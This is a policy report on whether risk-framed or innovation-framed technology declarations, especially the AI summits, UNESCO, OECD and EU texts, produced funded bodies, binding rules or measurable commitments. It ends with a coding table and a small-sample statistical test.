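The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that sponsors expert work on AI, began in June 2020 with 15 founding members, who committed themselves to the OECD principles. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts with their own staff and public funding. But Canada and France had announced plans for an international panel on AI in December 2018, before the OECD principles existed. The two governments initiated the partnership and provided much of its money, and the principles gave it a shared statement of values.

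In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work, which complicates counting the partnership and the observatory as two lasting results.

### UNESCO's recommendation and readiness assessments

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, which did not then include the United States, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its framing centres on human rights and dignity, and governments apply it voluntarily. Pasqua notes that member states have to report periodically on what they have done, which gives the recommendation more supervision than most declarations.

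The recommendation also called for UNESCO to develop a method for assessing how ready each country is to apply it. The resulting questionnaire covers a country's laws, society, economy, education, science and infrastructure. Local experts help complete it, and the process ends with a report recommending changes. In 2024 UNESCO was carrying out these assessments with more than 50 countries.

UNESCO produced the tool that the text called for and governments used it, which counts as follow-through. But an assessment describes a country's institutions and doesn't show that anyone improved them. Participation is also voluntary, and governments already planning an AI policy have more reason to take part.

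Chile is one of the better cases for an effect from UNESCO's recommendation. It was among the first countries to complete an assessment, and in May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent Congress an AI bill. The timing is consistent with an effect, but the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU does. The recommendation may have encouraged the government to act while the EU's law provided the model for the bill.

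### Which parts of the EU AI Act came from earlier texts

The clearest borrowing is the definition of an AI system. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software made with techniques from a list. In the final Act, lawmakers replaced this with wording almost identical to the definition the OECD had revised in November 2023, a month before the political agreement on the Act. Both describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The phrase is distinctive enough to pass the shared-wording test used for the cybercrime convention.

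Even here, the OECD and the EU influenced each other. EU governments and the Commission took part in the OECD's work while negotiating the Act, and the OECD had reason to finish its revision in time for them to use it.

A definition determines which systems a law covers but doesn't require anyone to do anything. A government could use the same definition in a law that only funded research. Countries can therefore adopt a declaration's definitions without adopting any of its duties.

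Some of the Act's duties do have a nonbinding source. Pasqua traces its requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in April 2019. Pasqua doesn't test other explanations, but the Commission wrote in its 2021 proposal that it had derived the requirements from the guidelines. The guidelines came out a month before the OECD principles, so they can't have resulted from those principles.

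| Part of the AI Act | Main earlier source | Effect in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | OECD definition, revised in 2023 | Sets the law's scope but creates no duty by itself |
| Human oversight | 2019 EU guidelines | Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2019 EU guidelines | Legal duty in most cases |
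| Environmental wellbeing | 2019 EU guidelines | Mostly left to voluntary codes |
| Checks before a product goes on sale | Existing EU product-safety law | Legal duty for high-risk systems |

The guidelines influenced what the Act requires, but they do little to explain why the EU passed a law at all. The Commission had advertised for members of the expert group in March 2018, before the European declaration. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, while seeking the Commission presidency. The Commission department that supported the expert group later drafted the law. The guidelines were therefore closer to an early stage of the Commission's own work than to an outside influence on it.

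The case for crediting the Act to the 2018 declaration is even weaker. Its signatories promised to address legal and ethical questions, which the Act does, but their main concern was industrial capacity. Crediting the Act separately to the declaration, the OECD principles and the guidelines would also count one law three times.

### The 2026 delay to the AI Act

The Act applies in stages, and the EU has already postponed some of the most demanding. Lawmakers adopted an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

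- February 2025: bans on certain uses of AI
- August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models
- August 2026: most of the other rules, and the start of enforcement
- 2 December 2026: extra bans introduced by the amendment
- 2 December 2027: rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, originally due in August 2026
- 2 August 2028: rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as toys, originally due in August 2027

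One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

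Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Her criticism supports treating the amendment as a postponement rather than a repeal. As of December 2026, the bans and the duties on general-purpose models are binding and in force. The high-risk rules, which contain much of what came from the 2019 guidelines, do not yet apply.

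### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, which also produced the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty's definition of an AI system also comes from the OECD. Pasqua points to an earlier nonbinding process, in which a Council of Europe committee held consultations and outlined possible elements of a treaty. But governments had created that committee in 2019 to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. Its outline was preparation for a treaty, so it would be misleading to count it as a separate declaration that later became one.

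The Council of Europe's committee started work two years before UNESCO adopted its recommendation, so the recommendation was not the origin of the Council's binding text either. The Council had likewise begun work on a binding text before UNESCO adopted its 1997 declaration on the human genome.

Golpayegani and colleagues reported that nobody had ratified the convention by March 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but no ratification other than the EU's.

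The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified but isn't a member state, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. The treaty then comes into force after a waiting period of at least three months, so even if all four ratified this month, it would not take effect before April 2027.

Governments that join the treaty must address risks from private companies, but they can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU says it will do so through the AI Act. Ratification therefore probably adds little to what companies in the EU already have to do. Some of those obligations depend on the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which the EU has just postponed.

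## What followed the AI summit declarations since 2023?

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, and none has led directly to a treaty or statute. The summits were followed mostly by government offices, reports and promises by companies. Most of these came after the first two summits, which focused on the dangers of AI, but the British and American governments had prepared their offices before anyone signed a declaration. The later summits, in Paris and New Delhi, attracted much more money, mostly private investment.

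### Institutes planned before Bletchley

Signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed to develop "relevant public sector capability" and to support an international network of research on the most capable models, but the declaration did not call for safety institutes. It specified no funding amount, responsible agency or deadline, only a plan to meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined the original 28 countries and the EU in October 2024.

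Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is the body people most often associate with the summit, but Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it a week earlier, on 26 October 2023 (Computing, *Rishi Sunak announces AI Safety Institute, outlines vision for global initiatives*). The UK government described it in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* as a permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had already spent four months building a team. The taskforce had started with £100 million, announced that April. The institute is therefore funded, but it did not result from the declaration.

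The United States announced its own institute on 1 November, the first day of the summit and two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. American officials must have planned it earlier too. The summit probably gave both governments a reason to announce their plans that week.

Governments that acted later are better evidence of an effect. The table covers the countries with the clearest records.

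| Country | When the institute began | Money or form |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Taskforce in April 2023, institute in November 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce |
| United States | Announced November 2023 | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of an existing government technology agency |
| Canada | Funded in April 2024, opened that November | C$50 million over five years |
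| Singapore | May 2024 | An existing university centre took on the role |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute |
| France | Early 2025 | Links existing agencies, with no new legal body |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million |

Canada and Australia clearly provided new money for their institutes. France's institute would count as a funded body only if its member agencies received new posts or separate funding for it. Britain and the United States created theirs by executive decision, so a later government could rename or close them without the legislature's approval.

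Japan, Canada and the others may have been copying Britain and the United States rather than responding to the declaration. The summit made the British model well known, but any large international launch would have done the same. Most signatories did not open a similar institute. Nine of the 28 original countries and the EU belong to the international network of institutes that followed. India opened an institute in 2025 but is not a member.

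### A scientific report and a testing agreement

The *International AI Safety Report* resulted more directly from the Bletchley summit. Governments there agreed to support a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

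More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full control over the content. Sunak had proposed a global expert panel before the summit, but he needed other governments to take part, and they agreed to at the summit.

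Britain's institute provides the secretariat, so no separately funded body produces the report. Governments did not promise to act on its findings, so a government that nominates an expert every year meets its commitment even if it ignores the report.

A smaller group at Bletchley went further than the declaration. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies backed cooperation on testing new models. China had signed the declaration but was not part of this group. The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. These agreements are more concrete than anything in the declaration, but they are voluntary and a company can withdraw.

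### Seoul and the network of institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes. Several governments had already done so, and Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes steady growth in the number of institutes in the months after Bletchley. The agreement to connect the institutes was new.

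The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network does not count as a funded body, because its members meet periodically and work for their own governments. But within six months, it did what the signatories had asked for.

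China signed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul declaration. The countries that built institutions were therefore a narrower group than those that had agreed on the danger, and most were American allies.

### Which companies published the frameworks they promised?

Sixteen AI companies signed a separate text in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The deadline, the next summit in France, made this a measurable commitment.

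At the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met the promise. In the latest count, from December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the eight without one included all three Chinese signatories.

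Of those eight, IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Counting both would raise the share from 60% to 70%, but neither document covers severe risks from advanced models in the way the promise required.

By 3 June 2026, little had changed among the seven signatories graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five had frameworks, but the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still did not.

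Three of the 12 frameworks can't be results of the summit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), these inspired the commitments. Nine of the other 17 signatories, a little over half, have published frameworks.

The dates suggest that the deadline helped. More than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February, just before or as the Paris summit opened. Companies that expected European regulation had another reason to write a framework, but that doesn't explain why several published in the same fortnight. G20 promises with deadlines tended to do worse than those without, so a deadline may work better when the task is only to publish a document.

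Publishing a framework was also only part of the promise. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below them. METR recorded which frameworks contain each element, and its lists can be combined to show how many signatories covered these points on paper by December 2025:

| Element | Signatories, out of 20 |
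|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Gave conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Gave conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Did all of these | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that the first four had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules but bases its grades on assessments by seven outside experts. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the reviewers complained of moving goalposts.

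Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option of a pause, but only if several leading companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. That is a much weaker promise than the one they signed in Seoul, which didn't depend on anyone else.

Even an unchanged framework can be hard to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the wording was often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell afterward whether it had kept its word. An outsider may therefore be able to check whether a company published a framework as promised, but not whether it kept the promises inside it.

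### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Lawmakers have since made some of these voluntary promises compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that breaks the law can face a civil penalty, whereas one that ignored the Seoul promise risked only criticism.

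The state laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the government. California gives them 15 days after discovering one. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours. Both laws require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The New York law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it is not yet a binding rule in the sense used here.

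The EU's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign but is still subject to the act.

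Some of these developments began before the Seoul summit, so they cannot all be credited to it. METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, a California senator introduced a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it, and Senate Bill 53 was its successor. EU negotiators had agreed on codes of practice for general-purpose models in December 2023.

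The Seoul commitments probably helped to spread the idea of voluntary frameworks. They extended the practice from three companies to companies in several countries and gave legislators published examples. In the findings of Senate Bill 53, California's legislators noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. This sequence fits hardening, in which soft law becomes binding law, better than anything in the AI principles of 2017 to 2022, except that the soft law came first from companies and a nonprofit and only then from a summit.

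The case also complicates the link between framing and what institutions do afterward. The binding duties are about danger, as the Seoul company commitments were, and they copy the most specific part of what was signed in Seoul. The leaders' declaration from the same summit was also framed around risk but promised much less, and no law clearly comes from it.

### Paris: two refusals and a great deal of private money

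About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security adequately. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry.

China had done the opposite, signing in Paris after staying out of the Seoul declaration. How much a text says about danger does not alone explain either pattern, since Paris falls near the middle in the word counts. Governments also react to who is hosting, who else is signing and what has changed at home. Britain and the United States had both elected new governments since Bletchley.

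The largest figures announced at the summit were for investment. President Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, mostly from private and foreign investors, including tens of billions from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus. The European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Companies and investors pledged about €150 billion of that, and the remaining €50 billion was to be public money, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres.

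None of these sums was promised in the Paris statement. The French total of €109 billion combined separate projects with different owners and timetables, and some of the investors would have built data centres somewhere anyway. Private investment shouldn't be measured on the same scale as public bodies' budgets, because counting the €109 billion as follow-through would make Paris look more than a thousand times as productive as the Canadian safety institute.

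Current AI is the clearest funded body to come out of the Paris summit. The partnership pays for open data, tools and other AI projects in the public interest. It began with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies such as Google, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The summit statement announced its launch. As at Bletchley, the organisers had arranged the money beforehand and used the signing to present it.

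An item about energy led to a new observatory on the energy use of AI. The signatories wanted one, and the International Energy Agency opened it that April, within two months. It does not count as a new funded body because staff of an existing organisation run it.

### Institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In 2023 the government had said the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Ministers now said it would leave out bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime.

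The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a move away from regulation and toward helping companies. The center remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

The testing continued under the new name. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This raised the number of major developers it had agreements with from two to five, under an administration that disliked the word "safety".

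It did not gain authority at the same rate. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, again voluntarily. President Trump put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gave NIST a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new access arrangement would be linked to CAISI's tests or run separately.

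The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became its coordinator. The AI Security Institute (2026) still lists the same ten members, and the network has published a document on best practice in testing. NIST (2026) reported that the members' early consensus reflected much of CAISI's work on automated tests, and added that CAISI would advocate for American interests.

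The institutes' funding is harder to track than their names because both belong to larger government departments. The British institute has far more staff and money than the American one, and already did before it was renamed. Its budget did not depend on the Bletchley wording remaining popular.

The survival of these bodies weakens the idea that framing decides what governments do. Once a government has hired specialists who can test advanced models, ministers with different priorities find uses for them, and renaming the existing team is easier than building another. Framing did affect which subjects the staff dropped. Britain's institute no longer studies bias, a change that would be missed by counting only whether institutes exist.

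### New Delhi: a wide agreement with few new institutions

The United States and Britain rejoined the summit declarations by endorsing the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists both among the first endorsers, with China, Russia and France. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterward.

The declaration commits governments to little, which may be one reason so many agreed to it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. Its seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras, include wider access to AI resources, AI for science, and training for workers. The declaration assigns no budget to the voluntary projects it mentions, such as a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. Downs and colleagues would expect commitments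 this shallow to attract broad support.

Ten months later, the visible results are mostly preparations for more meetings. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape it, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Hosts have volunteered for the summits through 2028.

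The summit series still has no permanent staff, and each host can let the previous summit's promises lapse without having to explain why. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the series' informal structure, host-set agendas and ad hoc secretariat have limited its effect on policy. It recommends a permanent secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that larger public events don't displace work on the most advanced models.

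An outside nonprofit, Partnership on AI, may fill part of the gap. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), it promised to track the commitments governments and companies made at past summits, although it can't require them to report to it.

As in Paris, the large sums came from investors. Fortune cited a $200 billion "boost" in its headline about the summit. Much of the money announced that week was for data centres planned by Indian conglomerates such as Reliance and Adani, some over about a decade. These plans serve the declaration's aim of economic growth, but the companies did not sign it and had commercial reasons to build.

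Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that attendance also grew, from about 100 people at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. They argue that organisers kept civil society groups away from the main discussions as the series turned toward innovation and national champions. Higher attendance may change who presses governments to act, though it is not itself follow-through on the declarations. Vendors were well represented in New Delhi.

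The New Delhi declaration is too recent to judge fairly. It names no agency, sum or deadline, which is a better reason for low expectations than its framing. The Geneva summit will be the first opportunity to see whether governments report on what they endorsed.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding agreement of September 2024, governments committed to creating two UN institutions, an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set up both by resolution in August 2025. The compact, which covers digital development, human rights and AI, fits neither main framing and is best classified as mixed.

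The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They presented its first report in July 2026, less than two years after the compact. The report covers seven subjects, from the likely course of AI progress to child safety. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

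The dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum of that kind. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and growth. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building national capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This difference may partly explain the change in tone between Bletchley and New Delhi, since a larger and poorer group of governments has more interest in getting access to AI than in restraining models that other countries build.

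Neither body has a secure future. The panel's mandate runs for three years, and the General Assembly has provided for only one more session of the dialogue. Neither is a funded body by the threshold used here, because the panel's experts keep their own jobs and the dialogue is a meeting. They are still much closer to what the compact called for than the New Delhi projects are to becoming institutions, because governments had specified both bodies in the compact.

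The panel also resembles the report that came from Bletchley, and both have the same chair. So a declaration about danger and a broad compact on digital cooperation produced similar scientific reviews. In both cases, governments could agree to collect evidence without agreeing on what to do about it.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has tried to create a more permanent institution. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization a year earlier at the annual World AI Conference in the same city.

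*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. The body's purpose is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", so the treaty's framing is mixed. The surrounding conference leaned more toward development. *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (Shanghai government, 2026) lists an action plan on cooperation and development and another on ethical governance among the conference's outcomes, and reports 400,000 visitors and a series of commercial agreements.

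Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi proposed in 2023. Xinhua is China's state news agency and had reason to stress the connection. The initiative was one government's proposal, not a text that several adopted together, so WAICO is better described as the result of a powerful government's plan than as follow-through on a declaration as defined here.

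Supporters and critics disagree about how much WAICO will matter. At a dialogue that Brookings helped to organise in July, some participants saw it as mainly for show, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. The claim about African membership seems wrong, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists ten African countries among the founders, about a third of the total. Togo, Sudan, Tanzania, Brunei, Iran, Vietnam and Georgia signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026), bringing the number of signatories to at least 36.

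The Chinese announcement gave no budget and did not say how many ratifications the treaty needs. The treaty does not count as a binding rule until it is in force, and WAICO does not count as a funded body until it has identifiable staff and money. China is rich enough to fund WAICO alone, but the organisation would then depend on one government, much as the early summit institutes depended on theirs.

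The United States has been building a separate group around Pax Silica, a nonbinding declaration it launched in December 2025 on securing supplies of computer chips, AI and critical minerals. The declaration had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a system for tracking shipments through Panama's ports.

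Pax Silica shows that a declaration centred on commercial and strategic advantage can lead to public funding within seven months. However, the department took the money from a fund Congress had already created under the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidises the semiconductor industry. Some participants in the Brookings dialogue thought the sums were small for the group's ambitions, and said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the most advanced American AI models.

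## Does either framing come out ahead when the records are compared?

Neither framing comes out clearly ahead. Among 24 declarations, those about danger led to new bodies and binding rules somewhat more often, while those about opportunity more often came with promises that outsiders could check. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, and many of the classifications behind them are open to dispute.

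### Coding 24 declarations

The codes in the table are this report's own. The sample consists of declarations on climate, biotechnology, the internet and AI with enough documentation to code, so it is not random. It omits the Antalya pledge, which is only weeks old, and texts that individuals rather than organisations adopted, such as the 2017 Asilomar AI principles.

Numbers in brackets are the calendar years between the declaration and the outcome. "In text" means the declaration itself contained the promise. A question mark means a careful coder could have decided the other way.

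| Declaration | Year | Framing | Funded body | Binding rule | Measurable commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar statement on recombinant DNA | 1975 | Risk | No | Yes? (2) | No |
| North Sea declaration | 1987 | Risk | No | Yes (4) | Yes (in text) |
| UN declaration on cloning | 2005 | Risk? | No | No | No |
| Gene-editing summit statement | 2015 | Risk | No | No? | No |
| UN norms for cyberspace | 2015 | Risk | No | No | No |
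| Paris Call | 2018 | Risk | No | No | No |
| Christchurch Call | 2019 | Risk | Yes? (1) | No? | No? |
| Global Methane Pledge | 2021 | Risk | No | No? | Yes? (in text) |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Risk | Yes? (1) | No | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 2024 | Risk | Yes? (1) | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments | 2024 | Risk | No | Yes? (2) | Yes (in text) |
| Okinawa Charter | 2000 | Innovation | No | No | Yes (in text) |
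| World Summit on the Information Society | 2003–05 | Innovation | Yes (1) | No | Yes? (in text) |
| Mission Innovation | 2015 | Innovation | No? | No | Yes (in text) |
| European AI declaration | 2018 | Innovation | No | No? | Yes? (0) |
| Breakthrough Agenda | 2021 | Innovation | No | No | No |
| G20 bioeconomy principles | 2024 | Innovation | No | No | Yes? (1) |
| New Delhi Declaration | 2026 | Innovation | No | No | No |
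| UNESCO genome declaration | 1997 | Rights | No | No | No |
| UNESCO AI ethics recommendation | 2021 | Rights | No | No | No |
| Declaration for the Future of the Internet | 2022 | Rights | No | No | No? |
| OECD AI principles | 2019 | Mixed | No? | No | No |
| Global Digital Compact | 2024 | Mixed | No | No | No? |
| Paris AI summit statement | 2025 | Mixed | Yes? (0) | No | No |

Ten of the 16 yeses have a question mark, mostly because it is unclear whether the declaration caused what followed. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but the plans for it predate the Bletchley summit. The yes for Bletchley therefore depends on Canada's institute, which opened a year later. Australia signed both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, so its institute could be credited to either. Earlier plans also make it doubtful that the Christchurch Call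 and the Paris statement led to the bodies credited to them.

Four laws are marked "No?" because something else explains them at least as well as the declarations do. They are China's ban on implanting edited embryos, New Zealand's law on violent online material, the EU's methane regulation and its AI Act. California's law on safety frameworks is marked "Yes?" under the Seoul company commitments, although some companies had frameworks before Seoul. The Global Partnership on AI would give the OECD principles a funded body, but it was planned before the principles.

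Other doubts are about thresholds. The collective targets of the Global Methane Pledge and the World Summit count as measurable, but promises without a date do not. These include the company reports promised in the Christchurch Call and the Global Digital Compact's promises to create UN bodies and not to shut down the internet. Asilomar counts as having been followed by a binding rule because of local laws such as the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, since the national guidelines were not law. Mission Innovation increased the budgets of existing research programmes rather than creating a body.

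### Counting outcomes by framing

The brackets in the next table show the lowest and highest counts possible if coders changed some or all of the doubtful codes.

| Framing | Texts | Funded body | Binding rule | Measurable commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11 | 3 (0–3) | 3 (1–6) | 3 (2–4) |
| Innovation | 7 | 1 (1–2) | 0 (0–1) | 5 (2–5) |
| Rights | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0–1) |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 (0–2) | 0 | 0 (0–1) |

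Six of the 11 risk-framed texts led to a funded body or a binding rule, compared with one of the seven innovation-framed texts. That is the largest gap in favour of risk framing, but five of the six depend on a doubtful code. Moving the cloning declaration to the rights group would widen the gap slightly by removing a failure from the risk group.

Measurable commitments were more common among innovation-framed texts (five of seven) than among texts with the other framing (three of 11). But most of these commitments were in the declarations themselves, so they are evidence of how the drafters wrote, not of what anyone did afterward. Only two texts led to a measurable commitment later, and both were innovation-framed, but the coding of both is doubtful.

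These outcomes may also favor texts about danger. The Hamburg Declaration of 2025 promotes the use of AI for sustainable development. BMZ Digital's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026) reports that the declaration's endorsers trained more than 256,000 people in AI skills in the first year. This training would not count in the table, which covers only bodies, rules and dated promises. The figure comes from the endorsers, and some of the training might have happened without the declaration.

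### How little a table this small can prove

Fisher's exact test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The statistician Ronald Fisher is said to have got the idea for it from a colleague who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. In the version taught at the University of Chicago, she tastes eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right.

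If 8 of 12 risk-framed texts and 4 of 12 innovation-framed texts had led to a funded body, the rates would be 67% and 33%. The 12 successes can be distributed among the 24 texts in 2,704,156 ways, and in 595,852 of them one group or the other gets at least eight. If framing had no effect and every distribution were equally likely, a gap at least this large would therefore appear about 22% of the time (p ≈ 0.22). Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

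A p-value of 0.22 doesn't show that framing has no effect either, because the sample may be too small to reveal one. *Statistical primer* gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). The top of the formula reflects how much the rates vary by chance, and the bottom is the square of the gap between them. With rates of two-thirds and one-third, the top is about 3.79 and the bottom is one-ninth, so n is about 34.1, which rounds up to 35 texts in each group. Fisher's test is stricter than this approximation, so 40 would be safer.

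With only 12 texts in each group, the same formula gives about a 36% chance of detecting the gap. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. Distinguishing 50% from 33% would take about 137 texts in each group, which is probably more than all the major technology declarations since the 1970s.

Comparing the actual risk and innovation groups gives p-values of 1.0 for funded bodies, 0.25 for binding rules and 0.14 for measurable commitments. Even the gap between six of 11 and one of seven has a p-value of 0.15.

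Either side could still get a significant result by counting selectively. A supporter of risk framing could credit the Chinese, New Zealand and European methane laws to declarations, but not the AI Act. Binding rules would then follow six of 11 risk-framed texts and none of the innovation-framed ones, with a p-value of 0.04. A supporter of innovation framing could count the World Summit's collective targets as measurable commitments, but not the methane pledge's. That would give measurable commitments for five of seven innovation-framed texts and two of 11 risk-framed ones, with a p-value just under 0.05. Neither result is significant when the same generous rule is applied to both groups.

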